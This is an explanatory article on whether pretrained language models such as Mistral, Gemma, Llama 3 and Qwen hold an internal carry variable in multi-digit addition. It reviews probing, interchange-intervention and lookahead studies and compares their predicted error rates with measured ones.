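# Do pretrained language models carry the one? The search for a carry variable in multi-digit addition

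## The carry in column addition and how to test a network for it

Column addition is the pencil-and-paper method for adding whole numbers of any length. A person writes the numbers one under the other, aligned on the right, and adds the columns from right to left. When a column's total is ten or more, they write only its last digit below the line and add the number of tens to the next column on the left. The amount that moves to the next column is the *carry*. With two numbers, the carry is 1 when a column's total is ten or more and 0 otherwise, because the total is at most 9 + 9 + 1 = 19.

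Language models are neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text from very large amounts of writing, a stage called pretraining. Afterward, many of them can complete "147 + 255 =" correctly without writing down any working, though nobody programmed column addition into them. Whether they have learned something like a carry is a question for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained networks compute internally. Addition is a convenient test case because, as Dalton (2026) points out in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, the intermediate values of the schoolbook method are simple and always known. A researcher can therefore tell in advance what the network should hold at each step if it works that way.

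### The column rules

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, write the method out as formulas for any number of addends. For two numbers the formulas reduce to three rules:

- column total = the two digits + the incoming carry
- answer digit = column total mod 10 (the remainder after dividing by ten)
- outgoing carry = ⌊column total / 10⌋ (the total divided by ten, rounded down)

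The incoming carry of the units column is 0. Every other column receives the outgoing carry of its neighbour on the right. Applied to 147 + 255, the rules give 402:

| Column | Digits | Incoming carry | Column total | Answer digit | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7 + 5 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Tens | 4 + 5 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 1 + 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits in the tens column add to nine, so the column sends a carry only because it received one. If they had added to 10 or more, it would have sent a carry regardless of what arrived from the right. If they had added to 8 or less, it would have sent none, since an extra 1 brings the total to 9 at most. Engineers who study adding circuits distinguish positions that "generate" a carry from those that "propagate" one, as in *Carry Propagation in Multiplication by Constants* (2008), which deals with binary numbers.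 In decimal addition, a column propagates a carry exactly when its digits add to nine, and a carry that passes through one or more such columns is called a cascading carry.

Cascades are uncommon because they require a column whose digits add to nine. If both digits are random, each of the 100 possible pairs is equally likely. Ten pairs add to nine (0 + 9, 1 + 8 and so on up to 9 + 0), 45 add to ten or more, and 45 add to eight or less. *Minimizing the number of carries in addition* (2012) gives the general probability that two random digits in base b produce a carry as (b − 1)/2b, which is 45% in base ten.

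Incoming carries raise the overall carry rate a little. The units column produces a carry 45% of the time, and the tens column 45% + 10% × 45% = 49.5% of the time. A theorem in *Carries, Shuffling and An Amazing Matrix* (2008) gives the rate for the j-th column from the right as ½(1 − 10^−j), which approaches one half as j increases.

The chance that k given columns all add to nine is 10^−k, or one in a hundred for two columns and one in a thousand for three. Random sums therefore rarely contain long cascades, and a model can do well on them even if it handles long cascades badly. Models do seem prone to error at the boundary between nine and ten. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) attributes a large proportion of wrong answers either to misaligned digits or to carry errors, in which the model carries when a column adds to 9 or fails to carry when it adds to 10.

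### Writing the answer from the left

A person doing column addition writes the units digit first, but a language model writes in reading order. It writes the leftmost digit before the digits to its right, even though those columns can affect it. For example, 147 + 252 = 399, while 147 + 253 = 400. The extra unit changes every digit of the answer, including the first one the model writes. To get that digit right reliably, the model must take account of all the columns to the right. The number of columns it actually takes into account is its lookahead.

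How much of a sum a model must compute in one pass depends on how it splits numbers into tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. Mistral-7B and Google's Gemma-7B give every digit its own token, as Baeumel and colleagues note, while Meta's Llama 3 usually puts three digits in one token. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen models also use single-digit tokens, while OpenAI's recent open GPT models group digits as the newer Llamas do. Mistral reads "147 + 255 =" as eight tokens and writes the answer in three more, one per pass through the network. Llama 3 reads four tokens and has to produce 402 in a single pass, with both carries resolved.

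Neither arrangement removes the difficulty. The single-digit model can write the 0 and the 2 later, but the 4 it writes first already depends on a carry that starts two columns away. The three-digit model has the same problem with longer numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes how a tokenizer of the Llama 3 type splits a six-digit number into two tokens. The model must therefore write the upper three digits of the answer before the lower three, even though the lower three may produce a carry into the upper three.

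### Where a carry could be

All these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and revises it in a series of layers. Each layer has attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) neurons. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, so a head could move a digit of 255 to the equals sign. MLP neurons work on one token at a time and can combine what the heads have brought there. Both add their results to the token's vector instead of replacing it, so researchers call that vector the residual stream. Its value at one token and one layer is a *hidden state*. The model uses the last hidden state to compute a probability for every possible next token.

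If a model has a carry, some part of these hidden states holds it. Experimenters have made three claims of very different strength about such parts, and it is easy to slide from one to another:

- a researcher can decode the carry from the hidden state;
- changing the decoded signal changes the model's answer;
- changing it alters the answer exactly as the column rules predict and leaves everything else intact.

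Decoding usually means training a linear probe, a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state with a threshold. The researcher fits the weights on addition problems whose carries are known and then tests the probe on new ones. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information needed to determine the carry, but not that the model has computed it. The units column produces a carry whenever its digits add up to 10 or more, so even if the hidden state records only the size of each digit, the probe can add the digits and apply the threshold itself.

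A probe can read information that the model doesn't use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes control tasks, which give words random labels to measure how much of a probe's success comes from memorising. These controls don't test whether the model uses the information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested this by splitting a probe that distinguished true from false in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into smaller features, then removing groups of those features from the running model. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Removing equally large groups that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

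*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both kinds of mismatch between probing and intervention in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the state at an object's position flipped the count, although probes could recover little from that state. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well from positions that no longer affected the answer.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, trained small transformers from scratch on three-digit sums, with one token per answer digit. When the models wrote the units digit first, so that no digit depended on a later one, a linear probe at the equals sign predicted the second answer digit with an accuracy of about 0.11, roughly chance. When the models wrote in the normal order, accuracy rose to 0.29, or to 0.69 in a version that read each input number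 as a single token. These models held some information about later digits because computing the first digit required it. The probe could not show whether they held it as a carry or in some other form.

A researcher can push a hidden state along the direction a probe has found and check whether the answer changes. A change is somewhat stronger evidence of a carry than decoding is, but almost any large enough push will change an answer. If the same push turns 42 into 52 on one sum and into 43 on another, the model is sensitive to that direction, but the direction does not represent a carry.

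Removing a carry should change the answer in a specific way. In 147 + 235 = 382, the tens column receives a carry and totals 8, so removing the carry must give 372. In 147 + 255 = 402, removing the same carry must give 392. The tens total falls from 10 to 9 and the column no longer sends a carry, so the network must also lower the hundreds digit. Dalton uses problems like the first, where only one digit should change, and counts a changed answer as a success only if it is the answer that the carry swap predicts. A part of the hidden state that meets this standard is a *carry variable*. Decoding the carry from the hidden state does not establish one, and neither does an intervention that merely changes the answer.

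### Swapping one value between two sums

To apply that standard, a researcher first writes down a *causal model*, a small algorithm proposed as an explanation of what the network computes. For two-digit addition, this model has a variable for each of the four input digits and one for the carry, which is 1 when the units digits add to ten or more. The units digits alone determine the last digit of the answer, and the tens digits and the carry determine the rest.

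The test is an *interchange intervention*, which uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the source and records one internal value, then runs the base with that value in place of its own and lets the rest of the computation continue. The researcher first does this in the causal model to get a prediction, then swaps the part of the network's hidden state that supposedly holds the variable and compares the result with the prediction.

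Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark of interpretability methods, illustrate the idea with base 17 + 25 and source 30 + 47. The base has a carry, since 7 + 5 = 12, and its answer is 42. The source has none, since 0 + 7 = 7, and its answer is 77. With the source's carry the base's tens part becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, while its units digit stays 2, so the prediction is 32. Other things that the swap might copy by mistake would leave different traces:

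| Copied from 30 + 47 into 17 + 25 | Answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 42 |
| The carry | 32 |
| The units digit of the answer | 47 |
| Both units digits of the question | 37 |
| The tens digit of the answer | 72 |
| The whole answer | 77 |

The last row shows why copying a complete hidden state is a poor test for a carry. If that state already contains the finished answer, the network will output 77, and the researcher learns only where the answer is stored.

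One pair is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs and report *interchange accuracy*, the share of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. This accuracy needs a baseline, because a swap that has no effect still scores about 50% on random pairs if the network adds correctly. Two random sums have the same units carry about half the time (0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5%), and for those pairs the causal model predicts no change in the output.

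Getting every answer right does not guarantee a high score either. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a tiny network for logical AND, which is true only if both its inputs are true. The network was correct on all four possible input combinations, but its interchange accuracy was 81.25%, because 6 of the 32 possible swaps produced a different output from the causal model's.

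### Learning which part to swap

The examples so far have assumed that the researcher knows which part of the hidden state to copy, but in practice a variable seldom has its own neuron. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS) to find where a variable is represented, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. They explain the method with another AND network, small enough to follow by hand.

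The network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden neurons. Its weights rotate the input pair by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the two hidden values add to more than 1.8. The hidden values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source input (1, 1). If the first neuron stored the first input, copying its value from source to base would make the network answer "true", as it does when both inputs are 1. Instead the sum is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer is "false". The hidden layer still stores the first input, but along a direction 20 degrees away from the first neuron's axis. Rotating both hidden pairs back by 20 degrees recovers (0, 1) and (1, 1). Copying the first coordinate from source to base and rotating forward again gives hidden values that add to 1.88, so the network answers "true".

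DAS learns such a rotation for a real hidden state, which has hundreds or thousands of dimensions. It rotates the base and source states, replaces a chosen number of coordinates in the base with those of the source, and rotates back. In one formula, the new state is

h_base + P Pᵀ (h_source − h_base),

where the columns of P are the directions to swap, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Together they span a *subspace*, and everything outside it keeps its base value. Training adjusts only the directions, step by step, until the network's output after the swap matches the causal model's prediction as often as possible. The network's own weights stay frozen. A fair test then uses pairs that played no part in the training.

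Because DAS searches for a subspace that scores well, a high score needs some scrutiny. Geiger and colleagues tried it on untrained networks with random weights. DAS found nothing in small ones, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input. They also found a subspace in a language model that behaved perfectly as a variable for whether one word entails another ("dog" entails "mammal"), then split it almost completely into separate records of the two words. The carry equivalent would be a subspace that stores the two units digits and leaves the adding to later layers. In the 17 + 25 example, the answer 37 would reveal this, unless the swapped state affected only the tens digit.

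Restricting DAS to rotations helps make it informative. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that under fairly weak assumptions, arbitrarily flexible maps can match any network to any algorithm. They also reached 100% interchange accuracy on a language task with randomly initialised models. Linear maps reduce this problem but can still mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe a hypothetical English model with an extra neuron that registers whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman but connects to nothing. A separate direction in the model makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two so that swapping the subject's gender turns "is" into "are", even though the model never uses gender to choose a verb. They therefore treat passing the swap test as necessary but not sufficient.

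A quick check is to compare the effect of the learned swap with that of copying the whole hidden state, which requires no training. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, re-examined results on CausalGym, a benchmark of grammatical tasks, where the effect of DAS was typically two to three times that of copying the whole state. They traced most such excesses to training that keeps rewarding a larger effect. A failed search doesn't rule out a carry either, because DAS usually looks for a flat subspace in one hidden state at a time and can miss a carry that the network spreads over several tokens or stores in a curved form.

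## Sums on which a carry must pass through a column that adds to nine

Sums like 147 + 255, whose tens digits add to nine, show a model's lookahead, the number of lower columns it uses to predict a carry. In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel and colleagues propose that this number is exactly one. They tested Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama 3 8B. Each prompt was a bare sum, such as "147 + 255 =", either alone (zero-shot) or after one solved example (one-shot), and the models wrote no working.

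### The guessed carry

Under this hypothesis, a model about to write a digit adds up the digits of the next column to the right and ignores everything beyond it. It therefore lacks that column's incoming carry, which can be anything from 0 to c_max = ⌊9k/10⌋ when there are k numbers to add. If t is the sum of the digits in the next column, the carry must be one of two values:

⌊t / 10⌋ or ⌊(t + c_max) / 10⌋

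If the two agree, the model has the right carry. If they differ, it picks one at random with equal probability.

When two numbers are added, the largest possible carry, c_max, is 1. In 147 + 293, the tens digits add to 13. The carry into the hundreds column is 1 with or without a carry from the units, because ⌊13/10⌋ and ⌊14/10⌋ are both 1. The hundreds digit is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, which matches the correct answer, 440. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add to 9, so the carry could be ⌊9/10⌋ = 0 or ⌊10/10⌋ = 1. The model writes 3 or 4 as the hundreds digit with equal probability.

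### Five sets of sums

To check where the errors fall, Baeumel and colleagues built five sets of 100 three-digit sums. The sets differ in what happens in the units and tens columns. The last three columns of the table give the share of sums on which each model, tested zero-shot, wrote the correct hundreds digit.

| Carries in the sum | Example | Tens digits add to | Mistral | Gemma | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
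| None | 231 + 124 = 355 | 8 or less | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| From units to tens only | 236 + 125 = 361 | 8 or less | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| From units through tens to hundreds | 246 + 155 = 401 | 9 | 77% | 81% | 100% |
| From tens to hundreds only | 252 + 163 = 415 | 10 or more | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| None, but a nine in the tens column | 256 + 142 = 398 | 9 | 71% | 86% | 100% |

Accuracy on the whole answer was within a percentage point of accuracy on the hundreds digit, so when a model got the hundreds digit right, it nearly always got the others right. Mistral and Gemma made almost all their errors on the two sets where the tens column adds to nine, as the hypothesis predicts.

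The size of the errors fits less well. A model that uses only the tens column would treat the two hard sets alike. If it adds a carry on a share q of the sums in each set, it should score q on the set that needs the carry and 1 − q on the set that does not, so the two scores should add to 100%. Mistral's add to 148% and Gemma's to 167%, with a sampling error of about six points. Some information from the units column must therefore reach the hundreds digit in both models, though not reliably.

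In the November 2025 version of their paper, Baeumel and colleagues replaced Gemma-7B with two newer models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B scored 94% on the cascading set, and they suggest that it tends to add the carry in uncertain cases. But that habit would have lowered its score sharply on the set with a nine and no carry, where it scored 80%.

Baeumel and colleagues also describe what the models write after a wrong first digit. For 246 + 155 = 401, a model that starts with 3 tends to continue with 391. The one-column rule would give 301, because it takes the units carry into account when the model writes the tens digit. Adding by column gives 391 only if the units carry is dropped. But for 256 + 142 = 398, a model that starts with 4 tends to write 400, whereas a false units carry would give 408. Baeumel and colleagues think the models write remaining digits that keep the answer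 numerically close to the correct one. Whatever the reason, the later digits depend on what the model has already written, so they are poor evidence of which carry it used for the first digit.

### What the models hold when they write the first digit

Baeumel and colleagues based their hypothesis on linear probes. They trained a separate probe for each answer digit and each layer on the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model outputs the hundreds digit. They used 4,500 sums for training and 500 for testing. In Mistral and Gemma, the probes recovered the hundreds digit well and the tens digit less well. Accuracy for the units digit stayed below 0.24 in every layer, compared with 0.10 for chance. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that these models do not use the units column at this point.

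However, the hundreds digit depends on the carry from the units column, not on the units digit of the answer, and a model can represent one without the other. Suppose a hidden state records only whether the units column produces a carry. If it does, the best guess for the units digit is 0, which is right for 9 of the 45 digit pairs. If it doesn't, the best guess is 9, which is right for 10 of the 55 pairs. A probe that predicts the units digit from this state would therefore score 0.19 on random digits, even if it read the carry perfectly. A score below 0.24 is thus compatible with a model representing the units carry, and the results on the two hard sets suggest that some trace of the carry is present.

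The results for Llama 3 differ because its next token is the whole three-digit answer, and the probes recovered all three digits with high accuracy. Llama 3 also made no errors on the two hard sets, so it can handle a carry that cascades inside a single token.

To test Llama 3 8B's lookahead, Baeumel and colleagues needed numbers long enough for the model to split into two tokens. They made three sets of 100 six-digit sums. In the first set, no column carries, as in 111,234 + 111,514 = 222,748. In the second, the hundreds column sends a carry into the thousands, across the boundary between the tokens, as in 111,721 + 111,435 = 223,156. In the third, a carry from the tens column passes through a hundreds column that adds to nine, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply on the third set. The later version of the paper reports that the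 70-billion-parameter model got the thousands digit right on 79%, 67% and 48% of the three sets, respectively.

Baeumel and colleagues take this as the same one-column limit. But the 70B model got each digit right only 70% to 79% of the time even without carries, so it had other problems with these prompts. There was also no set with a nine in the hundreds column and no carry, and a model that never carries out of a nine would show the same drop. The comparison does establish that the 8B model handles a cascade within one token easily but has difficulty when the cascade comes from the next token.

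### How well the prediction fits

Baeumel and colleagues predict accuracy on the hundreds digit by assuming that guesses are correct half the time when two digits add to nine, and that the answer is always correct otherwise. Two digits can add to any of 19 values, from 0 to 18, so the predicted accuracy is (18 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) / 19 = 97.4%. They report that this almost exactly matches the measured accuracy.

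This calculation treats the 19 sums as equally likely. But with random digits a nine occurs in 10% of columns, not in one of 19. The model then guesses on 10% of sums and gets half of those wrong, which gives 95%. The measured values are:

| Model | Zero-shot | One-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 94.6% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 97.1% | 98.0% |

With 5,000 sums per test, sampling error is about 0.3 percentage points. Only Mistral's zero-shot score is close to 95%, and the other three are two or three points higher. The apparent match with 97.4% comes from the wrong weighting.

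Scores above the prediction matter more than scores below it, because a model can fall short for many reasons but can exceed the prediction only by beating a coin toss when a column adds to nine. A model can do somewhat better than a coin toss without looking at the units column. That column produces a carry only 45% of the time, so a model that never carries out of a nine would score 95.5%. The test sums exclude answers above 999, which makes a carry into the hundreds slightly rarer and raises this ceiling to about 96%. Three of the four scores are still higher. In the November version, which calls the heuristic an upper bound on performance, Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8% zero-shot and 99.2% one-shot, both above the 97.4%.

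The errors therefore only partly support Baeumel and colleagues. These models fail at columns that add to nine, as a strict one-column lookahead predicts, but less often than it predicts.

### Adding more than two numbers

Adding more numbers allows larger carries and makes more column sums ambiguous. For four numbers, the largest possible carry, c_max, is 3. In 186 + 261 + 198 + 256 = 901, the tens digits add to 28, so the carry into the hundreds could be ⌊28/10⌋ = 2 or ⌊31/10⌋ = 3, depending on the carry from the units. Baeumel and colleagues list nine of the 37 possible sums as ambiguous (7, 8, 9, 17, 18, 19, 27, 28 and 29) and predict an accuracy of 87.8%.

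Here too the sums are not equally likely, but the last digit of a sum of random digits takes each value from 0 to 9 equally often. The model has to guess when that digit is at least 10 − c_max, which happens in c_max/10 of cases, or 30% for four numbers. A coin toss in those cases gives an overall accuracy of 85%. The next table compares both predictions with the zero-shot accuracy that Baeumel and colleagues measured on the hundreds digit, for sums of two to eleven three-digit numbers.

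| Numbers added | Predicted, sums equally likely | Predicted, random digits | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 94.6% | 97.1% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 79.2% | 83.4% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 72.3% | 80.4% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 64.3% | 66.1% |
| 7 | 71.9% | 70% | 50.7% | 35.7% |
| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 43.6% | 15.8% |
| 9 | 61.0% | 60% | 29.6% | 11.6% |
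| 10 | 55.5% | 55% | 16.1% | 10.5% |
| 11 | 54.0% | 55% | 5.4% | 12.2% |

For sums of up to five numbers, Gemma is fairly close to the corrected prediction and Mistral is somewhat below it. For sums of seven or more, both are far below it. Baeumel and colleagues suspect that the models saw few such long sums in training.

The units digit can be used to check this, because the units column never receives a carry. With four numbers, Mistral got the units digit right on only 64% of sums and Gemma on 58%. The models are bad at adding four digits in one column, so most of the decline on longer sums may have little to do with carries. The good match on the hundreds digit at four and five numbers could be partly a coincidence, with two different causes producing similar results.

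A model with a one-column lookahead can also do better than the prediction. If the tens digits of four numbers add to 27, the total reaches 30 only if the units column produces a carry of 3, which happens 2% of the time. A model that always picked the more likely carry would be right on about 95% of four-number sums without any information about the units column. Gemma's one-shot accuracy of 90.7% is better than a coin toss would give, but a model with a one-column lookahead could still reach it.

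### A noisy estimate in place of a coin toss

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a rival explanation, which allows for partial success on the nines. They propose that a model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down. They call this quantity the carry potential:

Φ = t₁/10 + t₂/100 + t₃/1000 + …

where t₁ is the digit sum of the next column to the right, t₂ that of the column after it, and so on. The true carry is always ⌊Φ⌋. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 293, Φ is 1.3 + 0.10 = 1.40, comfortably between 1 and 2. For 147 + 255 it is 0.9 + 0.12 = 1.02, and for 147 + 252 it is 0.99. If the model's estimate contains a little noise, it will often land on the wrong side of 1 in the last two cases and almost never in the first.

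Wen and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. Off-by-one errors were frequent where Φ was close to a whole number and rare in between. A curve that assumes normally distributed noise fitted the error rates with R² = 0.80, and the estimated standard deviation of the noise was about 0.05.

If the units digits are random, noise of that size would give about 69% accuracy on Baeumel and colleagues' cascading set and 76% on their set with a nine and no carry. Gemma-2-2B scored 68% and 75%. The agreement may be luck, since the noise level comes from another model and a harder task, but the coin toss cannot produce the general pattern of scores well above 50% and well below 100%. The coin toss also makes 147 + 253 and 147 + 259 equally hard, while the noisy estimate makes the second easier because its Φ is 1.06 instead of 1.00.

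Wen and colleagues also trained probes on the last layer, which predicted the incoming carry with 96.8% accuracy and the last digit of the column's own digit sum with 98.6%. When they recomputed answer digits from the two predictions, 86.7% were correct. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, but substituting the true digit sum raised it only to 90.5%, so errors in the predicted carry caused more of the wrong digits. They then pushed last-layer states from the average for the answer digit 4 with a carry of 1 toward the average for 5 with a carry of 2. States near the boundary switched digit after a smaller push than typical states did. However, at the last layer this direction also leads from one output digit to the next, so the push would change the answer whether or not the model computes a carry.

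So far, the account applies only to addition. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, fitted the same error curve to products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, and it fit worse than a flat line.

### Carry errors in frontier models

Larger models make similar mistakes on longer sums. *AI-rithmetic*, from February 2026, gave six models sums of two numbers with 1 to 100 digits, 100 sums per length, and asked for "just the answer". Accuracy fell as the numbers grew, and most of the models made errors at 20 digits. Carry errors and misaligned digits together accounted for 87.9% of the wrong answers from Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% from GPT-5 and 92.4% from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude made mostly carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini made mostly misalignment errors.

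The study counts "close carries", which are columns whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. They are similar but not identical to Baeumel and colleagues' ambiguous columns. About 19% of columns in a random sum are close carries, and just over half of these have digits that add to nine. In the rest, the digits add to 8 and a carry arrives, or they add to 10 and none does. One column of lookahead is enough for those cases. But when two numbers are added, close carries are exactly the columns where Φ is between 0.9 and 1.1, the range in which a noisy estimate should fail.

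Errors on close carries were also roughly independent. If a model fails on each one independently with probability p, its chance of getting a sum with n close carries right should be (1 − p)ⁿ. On sums with 15 close carries, the position of the first carry error roughly followed this rule, most closely in Gemma 3 27B. A model that passes carries along and one that estimates each carry separately could both follow the rule, because random sums rarely link one carry to the next through a nine.

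It is also unclear how many of these answers came in a single step, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can reason in hidden text before they reply, even when the prompt asks for the answer alone. Newer models also do better. In the June 2026 update of *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test of multiplication, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including five attempts at a product of two nine-digit numbers. Multiplication involves many more carries than addition, so the error rates in *AI-rithmetic* probably overstate how hard addition is for models of mid-2026.

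A model that reasons in writing doesn't need to look ahead, because it can work from right to left and write down each carry. In *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open reasoning models 50 decimal additions at each length from one to ten digits. Every model solved every sum at least once in 32 attempts, though this doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds. In *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B with written reasoning solved 15% of 15-digit sums and no 20-digit sums, mostly because it reached the limit of 1,536 tokens before finishing. Long cascades are not always the hardest sums. In Dalton's tests, the open model Olmo 3 did best on them (96.8% to 100%) and worst on sums that only look as if they contain one (65.6% to 73.8%).

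Tools remove most of the remaining errors. In *AI-rithmetic*, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed near 100% accuracy at all lengths and failed only when it did not run code or copied the result wrongly. A correct answer obtained through written steps or code is not evidence of a carry variable inside the network.

### Different mechanisms with the same errors

Even when a model answers immediately, errors on columns that add to nine do not show whether it has a carry variable. At least three mechanisms could produce the correct hundreds digit, 4, for 147 + 293 but be less reliable for 147 + 255. One part of the network might check whether the tens digits add to ten or more and pass a 1 or a 0 to the part that adds the hundreds digits. That would be a local carry variable that does not take account of a carry from the units column. Alternatively, many neurons might each respond to a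 particular combination of hundreds and tens digits and favour certain answers, with no single quantity representing the carry. A third possibility is that the network estimates the whole sum and takes the first digit from that estimate, in which case a small error could put 402 below 400 but would leave 440 in the four hundreds.

Success on test sums is no more decisive than failure. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, an AI agent wrote adders directly into the weights of two small Qwen2.5 models. All ten adders were exact on every test sum up to 30 digits, but the agent reported that a run of five to eight columns that add to nine can make them fail. Random test sums almost never contain a run that long. A network can thus contain a working adder that still can't reliably carry through a long run of such columns.

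In the November version of their paper, Baeumel and colleagues went beyond error patterns by intervening on Gemma-2-9B. They took MLP neurons in layers 28 to 31 that earlier work had tied to the tens digit of the answer, and copied their values from sums where the tens column sends a carry, such as 347 + 482 = 829, into sums where it does not, such as 347 + 231 = 578. If the neurons convey the carry, the hundreds digit in this example should change from 5 to 6. Across 200 pairs, the probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8.

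This is good evidence that the tens column affects the hundreds digit through these neurons. The source's hundreds digit was not simply copied, since that would have given 8 instead of 6. But this doesn't establish that the neurons hold a carry variable. They might hold the sum of the tens digits, 12 in the source and 7 in the base, while later layers determine whether that sum reaches ten. Testing two sources whose tens digits add to 12 and 15 would help distinguish these possibilities, because the sums differ but the carry is the same.

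## Reading carries from the hidden states of Llama 3 8B

A carry exists only if a network handles numbers column by column. A network that stored 147 and 255 as two magnitudes, and added them like lengths on a ruler, would reach 402 without carrying. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, looked for separate columns in Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. They started from the observation that wrong answers to long sums are often wrong in just one digit. For 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 = 833, models are more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834, which are closer to the correct answer. When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100.

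Levy and Geva's probe reads each digit as a position on a circle. It measures the hidden state along two directions, treats the two values as the coordinates of a point, and converts the point's angle into a digit, so 9 is next to 0. They trained it on 1,800 numbers up to 2,000 and tested it on 200 others. Averaged over the layers from the third onward, the probes recovered every digit of a number in 91% of cases for Llama and 92% for Mistral. A probe that used a single circle for the whole value succeeded in less than 1% of cases.

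They also tried to change one digit of the answer to prompts such as "375 + 0 =" by rotating that digit's circle half a turn at layer 3. For the tens digit, this should produce 325. Llama gave the intended number in 10% of cases for the tens digit and 15% for the other two. About half of the answers were within one of the intended digit. Substituting a random number would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the circles do affect the answer, but the model probably also represents the number in other ways.

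Later probes recovered the values of numbers more accurately. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) used a probe built from sine waves and decoded numbers almost perfectly from models' input embeddings. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extended this result to numbers in ordinary text in six models. Levy and Geva's failure to recover the value was therefore partly due to their probe. Their positive finding still stands, and it means that these models could represent a carry, though it doesn't show that they do.

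### Yan's probes

Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, looked for the carry in the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B. The prompts had the form "Calculate: 66+75 = ", and Yan recorded the hidden state at the final space, where the model predicts the start of the answer. The model solved 99.8% of the three-digit sums and 93.6% of sums with one to six digits.

Yan trained a separate linear probe for each layer and each target on 80% of the sums, tested it on the other 20%, and averaged the results over five runs.

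| Probe target | Sums used | Chance | Layers where it becomes readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of the sum: larger number first, smaller first, or a number plus itself | Two-digit sums for training, one to four digits for testing | 33% | Peaks around 10 for two digits and 14 for four |
| Which of ten neighbouring totals, such as 500 to 509 | 400 per total | 10% | Rises sharply from 16 to 19, then stays level |
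| Carry out of the units, tens or hundreds column | 1,000 per column, half with a carry | 50% | Rises from about 14, close to its ceiling by 19 |
| Each digit of a three-digit answer | 1,000 | 10% | Levels off after about 28 |

Peak accuracy in reading the carries was typically 95% or more, and up to 99%. The carry from the units column was most readable at about layer 18, the one from the tens at 19, and the one from the hundreds at 19 or 20. A carry would travel in this order, but the three accuracy curves rise together, and with only 200 test sums per run, a one-layer difference may be noise.

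Yan also used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer to see which token the model would output if it stopped there. On 1,000 three-digit sums, the correct token first ranked highest between layers 23 and 32, most often at layer 29.

Based on these results, Yan proposes that the model represents four things in order: the form of the sum, the column sums and carries, the digits of the result, and the token it will write. The digit stage seems to be partly independent of the operation, since a probe trained on the hundreds digit of sums reached nearly 90% on subtraction and nearly 80% on multiplication. Yan takes the order as a sign that the model computes answers instead of recalling them, but doesn't claim that one stage causes the next.

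The boundary between the carry stage and the digit stage is less clear than the list suggests. Yan names column sums as part of the carry stage, but the probes behind that label classify whole totals from 500 to 509. These totals differ only in their last digit, so the probe only has to read that digit, which is the sum of the units column without its tens. The experiment has no counterpart for the other two columns. The last digit of the answer is also a target in the digit stage, where probe accuracy levels off only after layer 28, although the carry-stage probes can read the same digit by layer 19. The layer 19 result came from four times as many sums, with the other answer digits held constant, so part of the gap between the stages may reflect how hard each probe's task was.

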